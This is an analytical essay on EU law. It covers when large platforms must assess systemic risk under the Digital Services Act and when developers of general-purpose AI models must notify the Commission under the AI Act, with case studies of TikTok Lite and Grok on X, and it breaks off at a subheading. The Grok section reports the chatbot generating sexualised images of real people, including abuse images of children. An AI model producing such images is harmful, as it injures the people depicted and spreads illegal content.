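# When Systemic Risk Must Be Assessed: Large Online Platforms and General-Purpose AI Models in EU Law

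## When the duties begin: designation and notification deadlines

Two EU laws require companies to assess "systemic risk", broadly the large-scale harm that their products could do to society. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, and covers risks such as illegal content and harm to elections or children. The AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and covers risks such as cyberattacks and help with building biological weapons. The duty to assess these risks begins differently under each law.

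### Platforms wait for a decision

Under the DSA, a company does not have to assess systemic risk until the European Commission has designated its service. Article 24(2) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least once every six months. If the figure is 45 million or more, Article 33 requires the Commission to designate the service as a very large online platform (a label that covers search engines here too). The stricter duties apply from four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation. Article 34, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces alongside Article 33, makes the first risk assessment due by that same date, so the company has to complete it within the four months.

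Passing 45 million users has no legal effect by itself, and Article 33 gives the Commission no deadline for acting on the figures. The Commission has used this procedure since its first designations in April 2023, and ChatGPT shows how long the gap between passing the threshold and having to comply can be. The chatbot passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), when it was still disputed whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine. Creatives Unite's *Commission*, a news report on the designation, puts the average for ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million users over the six months to 31 March 2026. The Commission designated the service on 31 August 2026, together with Reddit and Roblox. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services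 Act*, gives all three until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI's first DSA assessment of ChatGPT therefore falls due more than a year after the service passed the threshold.

A platform cannot block designation by withholding its user numbers, because the Commission may rely on any other information it has. In that case the company gets 10 working days to comment, and the Commission can proceed even if it doesn't respond. Under Article 33, the duties begin four months after the platform is notified of its designation and are not backdated, so a platform that under-reports its users breaches Article 24(2) but still delays its risk assessment. The Commission ends the designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties continue for another four months after that decision.

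### Developers report themselves

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as one with systemic risk from the moment it has "high-impact capabilities", without any decision being needed. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). Article 52(1), set out on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

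Recital 112, available as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains those last words. It says that training a large model takes a lot of planning and that developers allocate the compute upfront, so they can know before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that if this planning comes before the large pre-training run (the main run, which builds the model's general capabilities), the developer should estimate the total compute before that run starts. An estimate above 10^25 FLOP starts the two-week notification period. With a lower estimate, the developer need not notify yet, but it must keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, which in the Commission's view begins with that run.

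The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 52 means. A developer could object that planning a training run is not the same as knowing that the model will reach the threshold, since runs fail and budgets shrink. The Commission's test, whether the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, is also looser than the statute's "will be met", and the recital refers only to knowledge before training is *completed*, not before it begins. For frontier runs, the Commission still seems to have the stronger argument, because it would be odd for a company that has reserved a data centre for three months to claim that it does not know what it will do there.

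The arithmetic helps its case too. The guidelines offer a simple formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second and U the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40% of that peak, together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

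If the notification period started only when the run crossed the threshold, the developer would have until day 17 to notify. By then the cluster would have done about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. A 90-day run on the same machines would end at roughly 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. With a tenth of the chips, the run would cross the threshold on day 29 and the deadline would fall on day 43, so the developer could still train above the threshold for two weeks without telling anyone.

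The Commission's reading does not guarantee early notice either. If the developer makes its formal estimate on the eve of the run and then uses the full two weeks, the notification arrives around day 13, some ten days after the crossing. Only the requirement to notify "without delay" might rule this out, since nobody can assemble 100,000 chips overnight and the developer must therefore have known much earlier that the model would cross the threshold. To enforce this, a regulator would have to look at when the company committed the compute rather than rely on the date of the estimate.

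In the notification, the Commission asks for the compute figure, to two significant digits, and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it, but not for a risk assessment. According to the recital, the notification lets the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) anticipate a release and start talking to the developer early. This matters most for models whose developers plan to publish them openly, because after an open release it may be too late for some of the measures the Act requires.

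### The Framework, and the two clocks side by side

Developers can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign take on further deadlines tied to the notification. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each signatory to write a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and manages systemic risk. Among other things, the Framework must specify when the developer will run quick evaluations, the criteria for calling a risk acceptable, and the safeguards for each level of risk. The developer must confirm the Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of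 confirmation.

The table compares these dates with those for a newly designated platform, assuming that the developer uses all the time allowed and that release is still far off.

| Day | Model developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Receives notice of its designation |
| 14 | Last day to notify the Commission | |
| 42 | Last day to confirm the Framework | |
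| About 49 | Last day to give the AI Office access to the Framework | |
| About 122 | | Duties apply and the first risk assessment is due |

The developer has 42 days, about a third of the platform's 122, but this comparison makes the AI Act look more demanding than it is. By day 42 the developer must only describe its method, whereas by day 122 the platform must have finished its assessment. The developer assesses the particular model later, by a deadline that depends on the release date. The two periods also start differently. The platform's starts on the date of a letter from the Commission, while the developer's depends on what the developer knew and when, which outsiders can reconstruct only afterwards and with the developer's help.

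The four-week limit mainly constrains developers writing their first Framework. A developer that already has one from an earlier model will presumably meet the limit easily, since the Code treats the Framework as one document for the whole company.

The other limit, two weeks before release, can become the earliest deadline when the schedule is tight. Suppose a developer realises late in training that its model will cross the threshold, and plans to release it three weeks from that day. Its Framework is due on day 7, a week before the last day for notifying the Commission. If the developer then takes the full five business days to give the AI Office access, the Office has the document for about one week before release.

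### Contesting the classification

Some models above 10^25 FLOP will not be especially capable, and Article 52(2) lets a developer argue, when it submits its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Because the notification may come before training has properly begun, the European Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses (projections from smaller training runs to larger ones). The developer bears the burden of proof and cannot meet it by pointing to safeguards. In the Commission's view, good mitigations do not stop a model from being classed as risky, though they count towards the developer's later duties.

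Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the developer, who must notify again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 sets no time limit for the Commission's answer, so a signatory whose case is still pending on day 42 still needs its Framework. A developer that did no risk work while waiting would have been in breach the whole time if it lost.

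This is harsh on a developer with a good case, which may spend months complying with rules that never fitted its model. But suspending the duties while an objection is pending looks worse. A frontier training run takes a few months, so any developer could avoid the duties for most of a run by filing an objection.

Contests over classification may well become common. The threshold is a fixed number, but it is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that this standard changes as the field advances. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. As the most advanced models move further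 past the threshold, developers will have a stronger argument that a model just above it is far from the most advanced. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it judges such arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The developer can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 provides no equivalent process for developers whose models came under the rules by crossing the compute threshold. Their one explicit chance to object is at notification, and the article has no provision for a model that was near the frontier when its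 developer reported it but is outdated two years later.

### A model that crosses the line late

A model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after its initial training. For many language models, the guidelines allow training compute to be estimated as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore has an estimated total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and its developer does not have to notify. If the company decides some months later to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for further training, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

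For the Commission this is still the same model, and the count is cumulative. The two weeks run from the point at which the developer can foresee the new total, which in practice means when it approves the extra training. The developer gains nothing by splitting the work into stages. (A different company that does the extra training is in another position, and in the Commission's view takes over the duties only if its modification is large enough.)

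Near the threshold, a lot depends on which compute is counted. The guidelines include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. They exclude evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments, the training of reward models, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. They also allow an error of 30% either way. A reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25, so our developer may have been over the threshold from the start without misreporting anything. The guidelines do not expressly require it to notify based on the upper end of its range, though the "reasonably likely" test tends to favour notification once the range straddles the threshold.

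Extra training may push a model over the compute threshold when it is already on the market. The Commission expects developers to monitor compute throughout a model's life, including after release, so in its view the crossing still triggers a notification. A developer might reply that recital 111 of the Act, which explains how to count compute, covers only activities "prior to deployment". If the Commission is right, the developer cannot meet the Code's deadline for confirming a Framework two weeks before release, because the release has already happened. Only the deadline of four weeks after notification can still apply.

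Because the count excludes parent models, a small model distilled from a very capable large one could match the most advanced models while staying below 10^25. It would then have high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition, and the duties would apply from the moment it had them. Yet in a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission treats the compute criteria (the threshold itself and a similar one for modified models) as the only triggers for notification until it adopts further benchmarks. On that reading, the developer would have duties but would not have to notify the Commission, and the AI Office would have to discover the model some other way and designate it. The Commission has the power to close this gap by adding benchmarks.

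### A developer that never notifies

A developer whose model crosses the threshold breaches Article 52(1) if it does not notify the Commission, which may designate the model once it finds out. The duties then date back to the moment the model met the condition. If a model crossed in March and the Commission designates it in December, the developer has missed nine months of risk assessment as well as the notification. By contrast, a platform that hides its user numbers still gets four months from notice of its designation before its duties begin. If the Commission instead designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start on the day the developer learns of the decision, with no four-month period, even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

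The duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could designate models from that date. Its powers to demand information and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, so it had little means of enforcing the duties in the first year. Fines can now reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office cannot easily detect developers that fail to notify, because the companies hold the compute figures, so it has begun by requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and reads them as a sign that the Office expects developers to have checked already whether they meet the systemic-risk criteria. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly companies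 that had no informal contact with the Office, which is a sensible place to look for missing notifications. A developer that has stayed silent now also risks a fine if its answer is false, incomplete or misleading. The Office has also launched a whistleblower tool that staff can use to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Neither measure will catch a developer that receives no request and whose employees report nothing.

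### What is known about notifications so far

The Commission expected the first notifications within two weeks after 2 August 2025. They were due from every developer that had trained, was training or was planning a model above the threshold for release after that date. Developers whose models were already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

It is unclear how many notifications came in. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) reports that the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025, and that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, but it gives no count of notifications or designations. The Office must have at least a rough idea of which developers have models with systemic risk,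 since Mätzler notes that those developers received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first edition. Neither the question-and-answer page nor the July 2026 press release on enforcement names a model on such a list. The equivalent information for platforms is easy to find because the DSA requires the list of designated services to appear in the EU's Official Journal. Slaughter and May put the total at 28 after the August designations.

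## The yearly assessment cycle for platforms

A company must complete its platform's first risk assessment by the day the duties start, and another at least once a year for as long as the platform stays designated. It must also carry out one before launching a critical functionality, meaning a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. After each assessment, Article 35 of the DSA requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Once it finishes its reports on the risks and the measures, it must send them without undue delay to the Commission and to its Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the EU country where the company is based.

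An independent auditor must also check at least once a year whether the company complies with the DSA. Under the Commission's audit regulation (reproduced by Lexaris), auditors need high but not absolute confidence that they have not missed a misstatement, and audits should follow the same yearly cycle as the risk assessments. If the audit opinion is anything other than positive, the company has one month to report how it has dealt with the auditor's recommendations (Jóźwiak, 2024, *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*).

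In the last step of the cycle, the company publishes the audit report together with its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and any response to the auditor. Under Article 42(4), it must do so within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove information that is confidential, or whose release would weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The European Commission wants companies to justify each removal to the regulators and to show where it was made, for example by blacking out the text.

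The publication deadline depends on the audit, so by the deadline a company may have finished a newer assessment that no auditor has examined. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, as it stood in April 2025, did not cover this case. Since an update in February 2026, the Commission has told companies to publish their latest assessment, audited or not. Readers get more recent information but must wait for a later audit to learn whether an auditor agrees with it.

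### The first cycle in dates

The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023. Counting from that day, their first assessments were due by 25 August 2023, their first audits a year later, and their public reports by 25 November 2024. The exact deadlines fell a few days later, depending on when each company received the decision.

X's first report is unusually well documented because a journalist asked the Commission for a copy in September 2023 and, when it refused, complained to the European Ombudsman. The table combines Jóźwiak's dates for the whole group with the dates for X in the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*.

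| Date | Step | Time since 25 August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | Commission designates X and 18 other services | |
| 25 August 2023 | First assessments due | 0 |
| 14 September 2023 | Commission receives X's report | 20 days |
| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens an investigation of X | Almost 4 months |
| August 2024 | Auditor completes the report on X | About 12 months |
| 27 November 2024 | X publishes a redacted version of its 2023 report | 15 months |

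The Commission received the report within three weeks of the due date, but the public did not see it for another 440 days. During that time, the Commission relied partly on the report when it opened its investigation of X, and by the end of October 2024 it had started seven proceedings against platforms. According to Jóźwiak, all seven concerned risk assessment and mitigation, among other things, and the public had not yet seen any of the reports.

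Some of the reports published that November were much more up to date. In the Commission's view, the duty to publish begins only in the second year, so the first 19 services had to publish their 2024 assessments but not their 2023 ones. Eurochild's *Online platforms risk assessment reports under the DSA fall short* reviewed six services, using the 2024 reports for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube but the 2023 reports for TikTok, X and Snapchat. Comparing Instagram with TikTok using these reports therefore means comparing assessments made about a year apart.

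The Commission's view also lets newly designated services wait a long time before publishing a risk assessment. For ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, the first assessments are due in January 2027 and the first audits in January 2028, but the companies can wait until about April 2028 to publish. They would then have to publish only the newer assessment. The Commission encourages companies to publish the first one as well, but OpenAI could decline.

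From the second year on, the lag is shorter. Suppose a platform finishes its assessment every 25 August, receives its audit report the same day and takes the full three months to publish. If a problem appears the day after an assessment closes, the Commission reads about it 12 months later and the public after 15 months. If the problem appears just before the assessment closes, the Commission may learn of it within days and the public within about three months.

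In practice the data can be older than that. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) cites TikTok's count of videos it labelled as AI-generated, which covers 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. If TikTok submitted its report at the end of August, the activity it describes was 5 to 17 months old when the Commission received it and 8 to 20 months old by the end of November.

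Companies can publish sooner, since Article 42(4) sets only a latest date, and the European Ombudsman noted that several had done so before their audits were complete. The Commission has been less willing to release reports itself. It argued that public reactions could interfere with the auditors' work, and it treated X's entire report as confidential. The Ombudsman called this maladministration, noting that the Commission had announced its own preliminary findings against X while the audit was still under way. The concern about auditors is weak in any case, because a competent auditor should be able to work while journalists read the same document.

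### What successive rounds show

The services designated in April 2023 have now been through four assessment rounds. Reviews of the published reports differ in sample and subject but mostly agree that the reports' presentation has improved faster than their content.

The first published round set a low baseline. In the reports of 19 services, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found little analysis of how platform design creates risk, few metrics and no new information about whether mitigation works. Snap, for example, spent seven pages on users' well-being but mostly discussed harmful content and did not discuss features such as the one that recommends adults' accounts to minors.

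The longest comparison, *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reviews the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It covers only risks to fundamental rights. Most of the 2023 reports had no section on these risks, but by 2025 every platform except YouTube had one. ECNL found that the substance of the reports had not improved as much. In 2025, for example, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing which rights were most affected or how it had arrived at the rating.

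*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society networks Liberties and EPD, reached a similar result on elections and public debate. It compared the reports published in November 2024 and November 2025 for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X, and added LinkedIn in the second year. It rated the companies on four benchmarks, including whether outsiders could check that mitigation works. None scored above "limited", the middle of a five-point scale. The two groups also found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical, although Instagram has a younger audience and relies more on influencers.

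Both reviews come from advocacy organisations that chose their own criteria, and some of what they ask for, such as figures on how varied a user's feed is, goes beyond what the DSA explicitly requires. Their case is strongest when they point to missing explanations or duplicated reports, which others can easily verify.

#### Do the reports keep up with events?

The most direct evidence on changes during the year concerns monetisation programmes, through which platforms pay people for their content. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) checked the third-year reports of seven social media services against what the companies had disclosed about these programmes. The companies had launched or retired several monetisation features during the period, but no company had adequately assessed the risks. Scores ranged from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 for X. What To Fix campaigns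 only on this issue, so its scores don't show how well the reports cover other product changes.

Platforms have also omitted relevant evidence in their own records from their risk reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 complaints (about 51%). TikTok reinstated roughly 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, while reporting over 98% accuracy for its automated moderation. These figures can all be true, since users presumably appeal the decisions most likely to be wrong, but ECNL found no serious discussion of them in either company's risk report.

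ECNL also criticises platforms for ignoring outside research from the assessment period, but one of its examples is weaker than it looks. The Amnesty work on TikTok's feed that ECNL links to dates from October 2025. According to What To Fix's *DSA Risk Assessments*, that year's reports were due at the Commission in August, so TikTok could hardly have discussed the work in time. Under a yearly cycle, its next regular chance came in August 2026.

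The 2026 reports, most of them public by 1 December, reflect recent events. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their child protection against guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. These came out only weeks before the 2025 reports were due, so the public had to wait about 16 months to see most companies apply them. Snapchat added the risks of under-13s getting onto the platform and of criminals recruiting children. Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but it now appears across all kinds of harm. Google added risks from people turning to AI when they think about suicide.

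Some old positions remain in the new reports. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok allegedly generated without people's consent, yet its report discusses such imagery mainly as something users make elsewhere and post on the platform. Scott and Jahangir used a search tool that matches exact words, and some reports were still missing, so their survey is better evidence of which topics companies raised than of how well the companies analysed those topics.

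Enforcement has not reliably corrected a weak assessment before the next one is due. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024, partly over "rabbit holes", in which the recommendation system keeps showing a user similar harmful videos. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission did not announce its preliminary finding that TikTok had assessed this risk inadequately until November 2026, 33 months later. By then, three more yearly assessments had fallen due.

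#### The regulators' own yearly report

The DSA also requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to publish a yearly overview of the main risks and of best practices for reducing them. Jóźwiak expected the first edition by February 2025, but it appeared on 18 November 2025, about a year after the reports it drew on became public (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*).

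The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published the second edition faster, on 1 July. It covered the reports that 23 platforms and two search engines had submitted between 17 February 2025 and 16 February 2026. Companies with an August deadline still had only about two months to use it. It would have given them little help, because the Board again declined to name any practice as best or even good, and stated that the report was not guidance on compliance. The Board hopes to identify best practices in future editions.

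### The case for a fixed cycle, and against it

Supporters of a fixed cycle value comparable reports. The Commission wants the public to be able to compare a company's own assessment with the auditor's, and under recital 85 of the DSA, successive assessments should build on each other and show how risks develop. A common date alone does not make reports comparable. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. Comparing one company's reports over time should be easier, but Liberties and EPD found that platforms did not publish the baseline figures needed to do so.

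A known date also helps companies plan their data collection, auditors schedule their work, and researchers know when to submit evidence and expect an answer. The drawback is that a company that learns of a problem in September has little reason to write about it before the following August. The rule on critical functionalities covers part of this gap, but it applies only when the company itself launches something, not when users start to misuse an existing feature.

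Another question is whether the assessments lead to learning from year to year. Before the first reports came out, the Center for Democracy & Technology and its partners hoped that publication would let outsiders spot gaps and spread good practice (CDT, 2024, joint statement). A year later, Liberties and EPD concluded that the second set of published reports showed consolidation rather than learning. The 2026 reports give some reason to be less pessimistic, at least on children and generative AI.

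The reports in the first cycle were plainly out of date when they appeared, as critics say. But many platform risks change slowly. TikTok's rabbit holes were a concern in early 2024 and still are, so a good analysis of them would have been worth reading a year later. This is a better reply to the criticism than the usual one, which is that the public has faster sources. For instance, platforms must send their reasons for removing content to a public database, which lets outsiders follow moderation decisions almost in real time. The database is useful for counting removals, but it doesn't show whether a recommendation system is making teenagers miserable.

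Critics also fear that the assessments are mere "check box" exercises, as ECNL puts it, or a "compliance ritual", in the words of Liberties and EPD. The evidence mostly suggests that the yearly schedule is not the cause. Companies have had no official method to follow, and the clearest recent improvement came on child protection, where the Commission had issued detailed guidelines on what it expected. Political pressure over children's safety was rising at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone. Still, a company that can satisfy the regulator with vague text once a year could do so twice a year. Moving to six months, the interval at which AI developers update some of their risk reports under the Code, would cut the public's longest wait from 15 months to nine but double the number of assessments. Requiring platforms to publish each assessment as soon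 as it is finished would cut that wait to 12 months with no extra assessments, and the public could read OpenAI's first one in January 2027.

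## Assessment before a platform launches a critical feature

A platform can change a great deal between yearly assessments. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) therefore also requires the company to assess the risks "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact". The Commission calls this an ad hoc risk assessment. The DSA does not define the terms that determine when one is due, and neither of the Commission's two main cases on the rule has produced a decision on what they mean.

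### What the words cover

In ordinary language, a functionality is something a service does or lets its users do. A scheme that pays people for watching videos fits this definition. The law doesn't specify that the functionality must be new, although the Commission adds that word when it paraphrases the rule. This could matter when a company opens an existing feature to new users. For example, giving teenagers access to a chatbot previously limited to adults may require only a small code change, but it could change a platform's risks more than most new features do.

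Deploying presumably means making the feature available to people who use the service in the EU, so building it and testing it on staff would not count. The law sets no minimum gap between assessment and launch, and the company does not need the European Commission's approval to launch. In its questions and answers on risk reports, the Commission tells companies to send ad hoc reports without undue delay once they are complete, but in both of its cases it has said the report must be sent before launch. Article 34 itself only requires the assessment to be done before launch.

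The company must judge what is "likely" in advance, using what it knows or could reasonably find out. It has not broken this rule if a feature later causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, but a reckless launch breaks the rule even if no harm follows. According to recital 90 of the DSA, which the European Board for Digital Services quotes in its 2026 report, companies should use the best available information and test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

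"Critical" is the hardest word to interpret. It has to mean more than "noticeable", or the rule would cover almost every update. Since Article 34 ties assessments to the severity and probability of the risks, a sensible test is whether the feature could overturn a main conclusion of the last assessment, for example by turning a risk that the company rated low into a high one. Both the Commission's questions and answers and the Board's report omit the word and describe the rule as covering features likely to have "an impact", which, taken literally, would cover far more launches. This is probably just loose drafting, because the Commission used the full wording in its two cases, but it doesn't help companies work out which launches require an assessment.

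Beneficial impacts also count. An age check that keeps most children off a pornography site could greatly reduce one risk while creating another for the privacy of adults. The law as written would require the company to assess the age check before launch, like any other critical functionality.

The end of the clause is also ambiguous. It refers to an impact on "the risks identified pursuant to this Article", which a company could read as the risks it has already identified in earlier assessments. But then a company that had overlooked more risks would have to assess fewer features before launch, which can't be right. The Commission instead refers to the risks that companies are *obliged* to identify. On that reading, a company isn't excused from assessing a feature before launch because last year's report missed the relevant risk.

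### Who decides

The company makes the first decision about whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact. This is partly circular, because the company must look at the feature's risks before it can decide. In practice, every platform needs a short screening step before the full assessment, and the DSA does not describe one.

If the Commission later disagrees with the company, it can demand information, open formal proceedings, order a temporary suspension in urgent cases and eventually fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge such a decision in the EU courts. But a company that wrongly decides it needs no assessment has no report to send, so the Commission will usually learn of the feature only when it becomes public.

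### TikTok Lite

The Commission first acted on the rule in April 2024, when TikTok launched a separate version of its app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. The new app's reward programme let users over 18 earn points for tasks such as watching videos, liking content and inviting friends, and exchange them for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own coins (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). The Commission worried that the rewards would encourage addictive use, particularly among children, because it suspected that TikTok had no effective way of checking ages.

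On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the app. TikTok did not produce it, even after the Commission extended the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, announced that it intended to suspend the programme across the EU, and gave TikTok two days to reply. Euronews (2024) reported that failing to answer the information request could also cost the company up to 1% of its annual turnover. TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April.

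The case ended on 5 August 2024, 105 days after it began. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok committed to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get round this commitment. The Commission made both commitments binding, so breaking either one would itself breach the DSA. Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024) reported that the Commission found no infringement and imposed no fine.

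This result came quickly compared with the 33 months the Commission needed for a preliminary finding on TikTok's recommendation system. It was easier to reach because the Commission could ask for a particular document, which TikTok either had or did not have, rather than argue about the quality of a long report. The programme was also small and new, so TikTok lost little by giving it up, whereas a company whose main product depended on the feature would have fought harder.

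The settlement also did not clarify the law, because the Commission never had to prove that the programme was likely to have a critical impact and TikTok never had to explain why it might have thought otherwise. Other companies could still learn from the Commission's approach, which treated a launch in two of the 27 EU countries as deployment and a reward scheme in a spin-off app as part of the designated service.

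### Grok on X

The second case concerns a feature much more closely tied to the platform. Grok is an AI chatbot made by X's own corporate group. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has built it into the platform since 2024 for uses that include generating text and images and adding context to users' posts.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could give Grok a photo of a real person and have it generate an image of that person undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Users could post the results on X, the same platform where they had made them.

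On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers two duties. The first is the general duty to assess and reduce the risks from Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental health. The second is to carry out an ad hoc assessment of Grok functions with a critical impact on X's risks, and send it to the Commission, before deploying them. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is strong language for the start of a case but still only a suspicion.

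The yearly cycle could not have caught this in time, because X's assessments fall due around the end of August and the next one was due some eight months after the scandal. Vergnolle found that none of X's first three yearly reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X has two plausible defences. The first is that Grok is a separate service, outside the scope of X's duties. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. That seems right at least for the version that answers inside X posts, since users don't have to leave the platform to use it.

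X's other possible defence concerns when an assessment was due. Grok could already generate images in 2024, so X might say that photo editing was an improvement to an existing function, not a new one. But if a functionality is something users can do, undressing a real classmate is a different functionality from drawing an imaginary person, even if the same model does both. The Commission will still have to say which launches needed an assessment, and other companies would learn from its answer how finely they must divide a product that changes every few weeks.

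By 3 December 2026 the case had been open for 311 days, nearly three times as long as the TikTok Lite case, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings. Vergnolle points to heavy pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. The case is also harder because it concerns a chatbot that X uses throughout its service, rather than a reward scheme that TikTok could switch off.

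### Four borderline changes

#### A new recommender model

Suppose a video platform replaces the model that chooses what people see next. The ranking may affect users more than any visible feature, even though no button changes and the company can say that the service still ranks videos. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published in November 2026, the alleged harm comes from the recommender itself. Isola notes that it may show users one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image.

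Whether a ranking update requires a new assessment should depend on what changed. If every retrained model required one, a platform that adjusts its ranking each week would have to write assessments continually. Retraining the same model on fresh data would usually not require a new assessment. Switching from showing people what their friends share to showing them whatever keeps them watching longest probably would, because the company could no longer rely on its earlier conclusions about compulsive use.

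The Grok case may not settle this. The Commission is examining X's announced switch to a Grok-based recommender under the investigation it opened in 2023, as Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* also reports. That investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems. The Commission's announcement mentions the ad hoc duty only for Grok's functions in X.

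#### A gradual rollout

Companies often release a feature in stages. A platform with 100 million EU users might give a feature to 1% of them in the first week, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and everyone in the fourth. If "deploying" meant only the final stage, 50 million people could have the feature before the company had assessed its risks. The rule would then have little effect, so "prior to deploying" must refer to an earlier stage. The TikTok Lite case supports this reading, because the Commission acted before the app reached a third country.

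A company still needs an assessment before the first stage, even if it argues that the early stages will provide the evidence for a good one. That evidence is a reason to update the assessment before each larger stage.

#### A test on 1% of users

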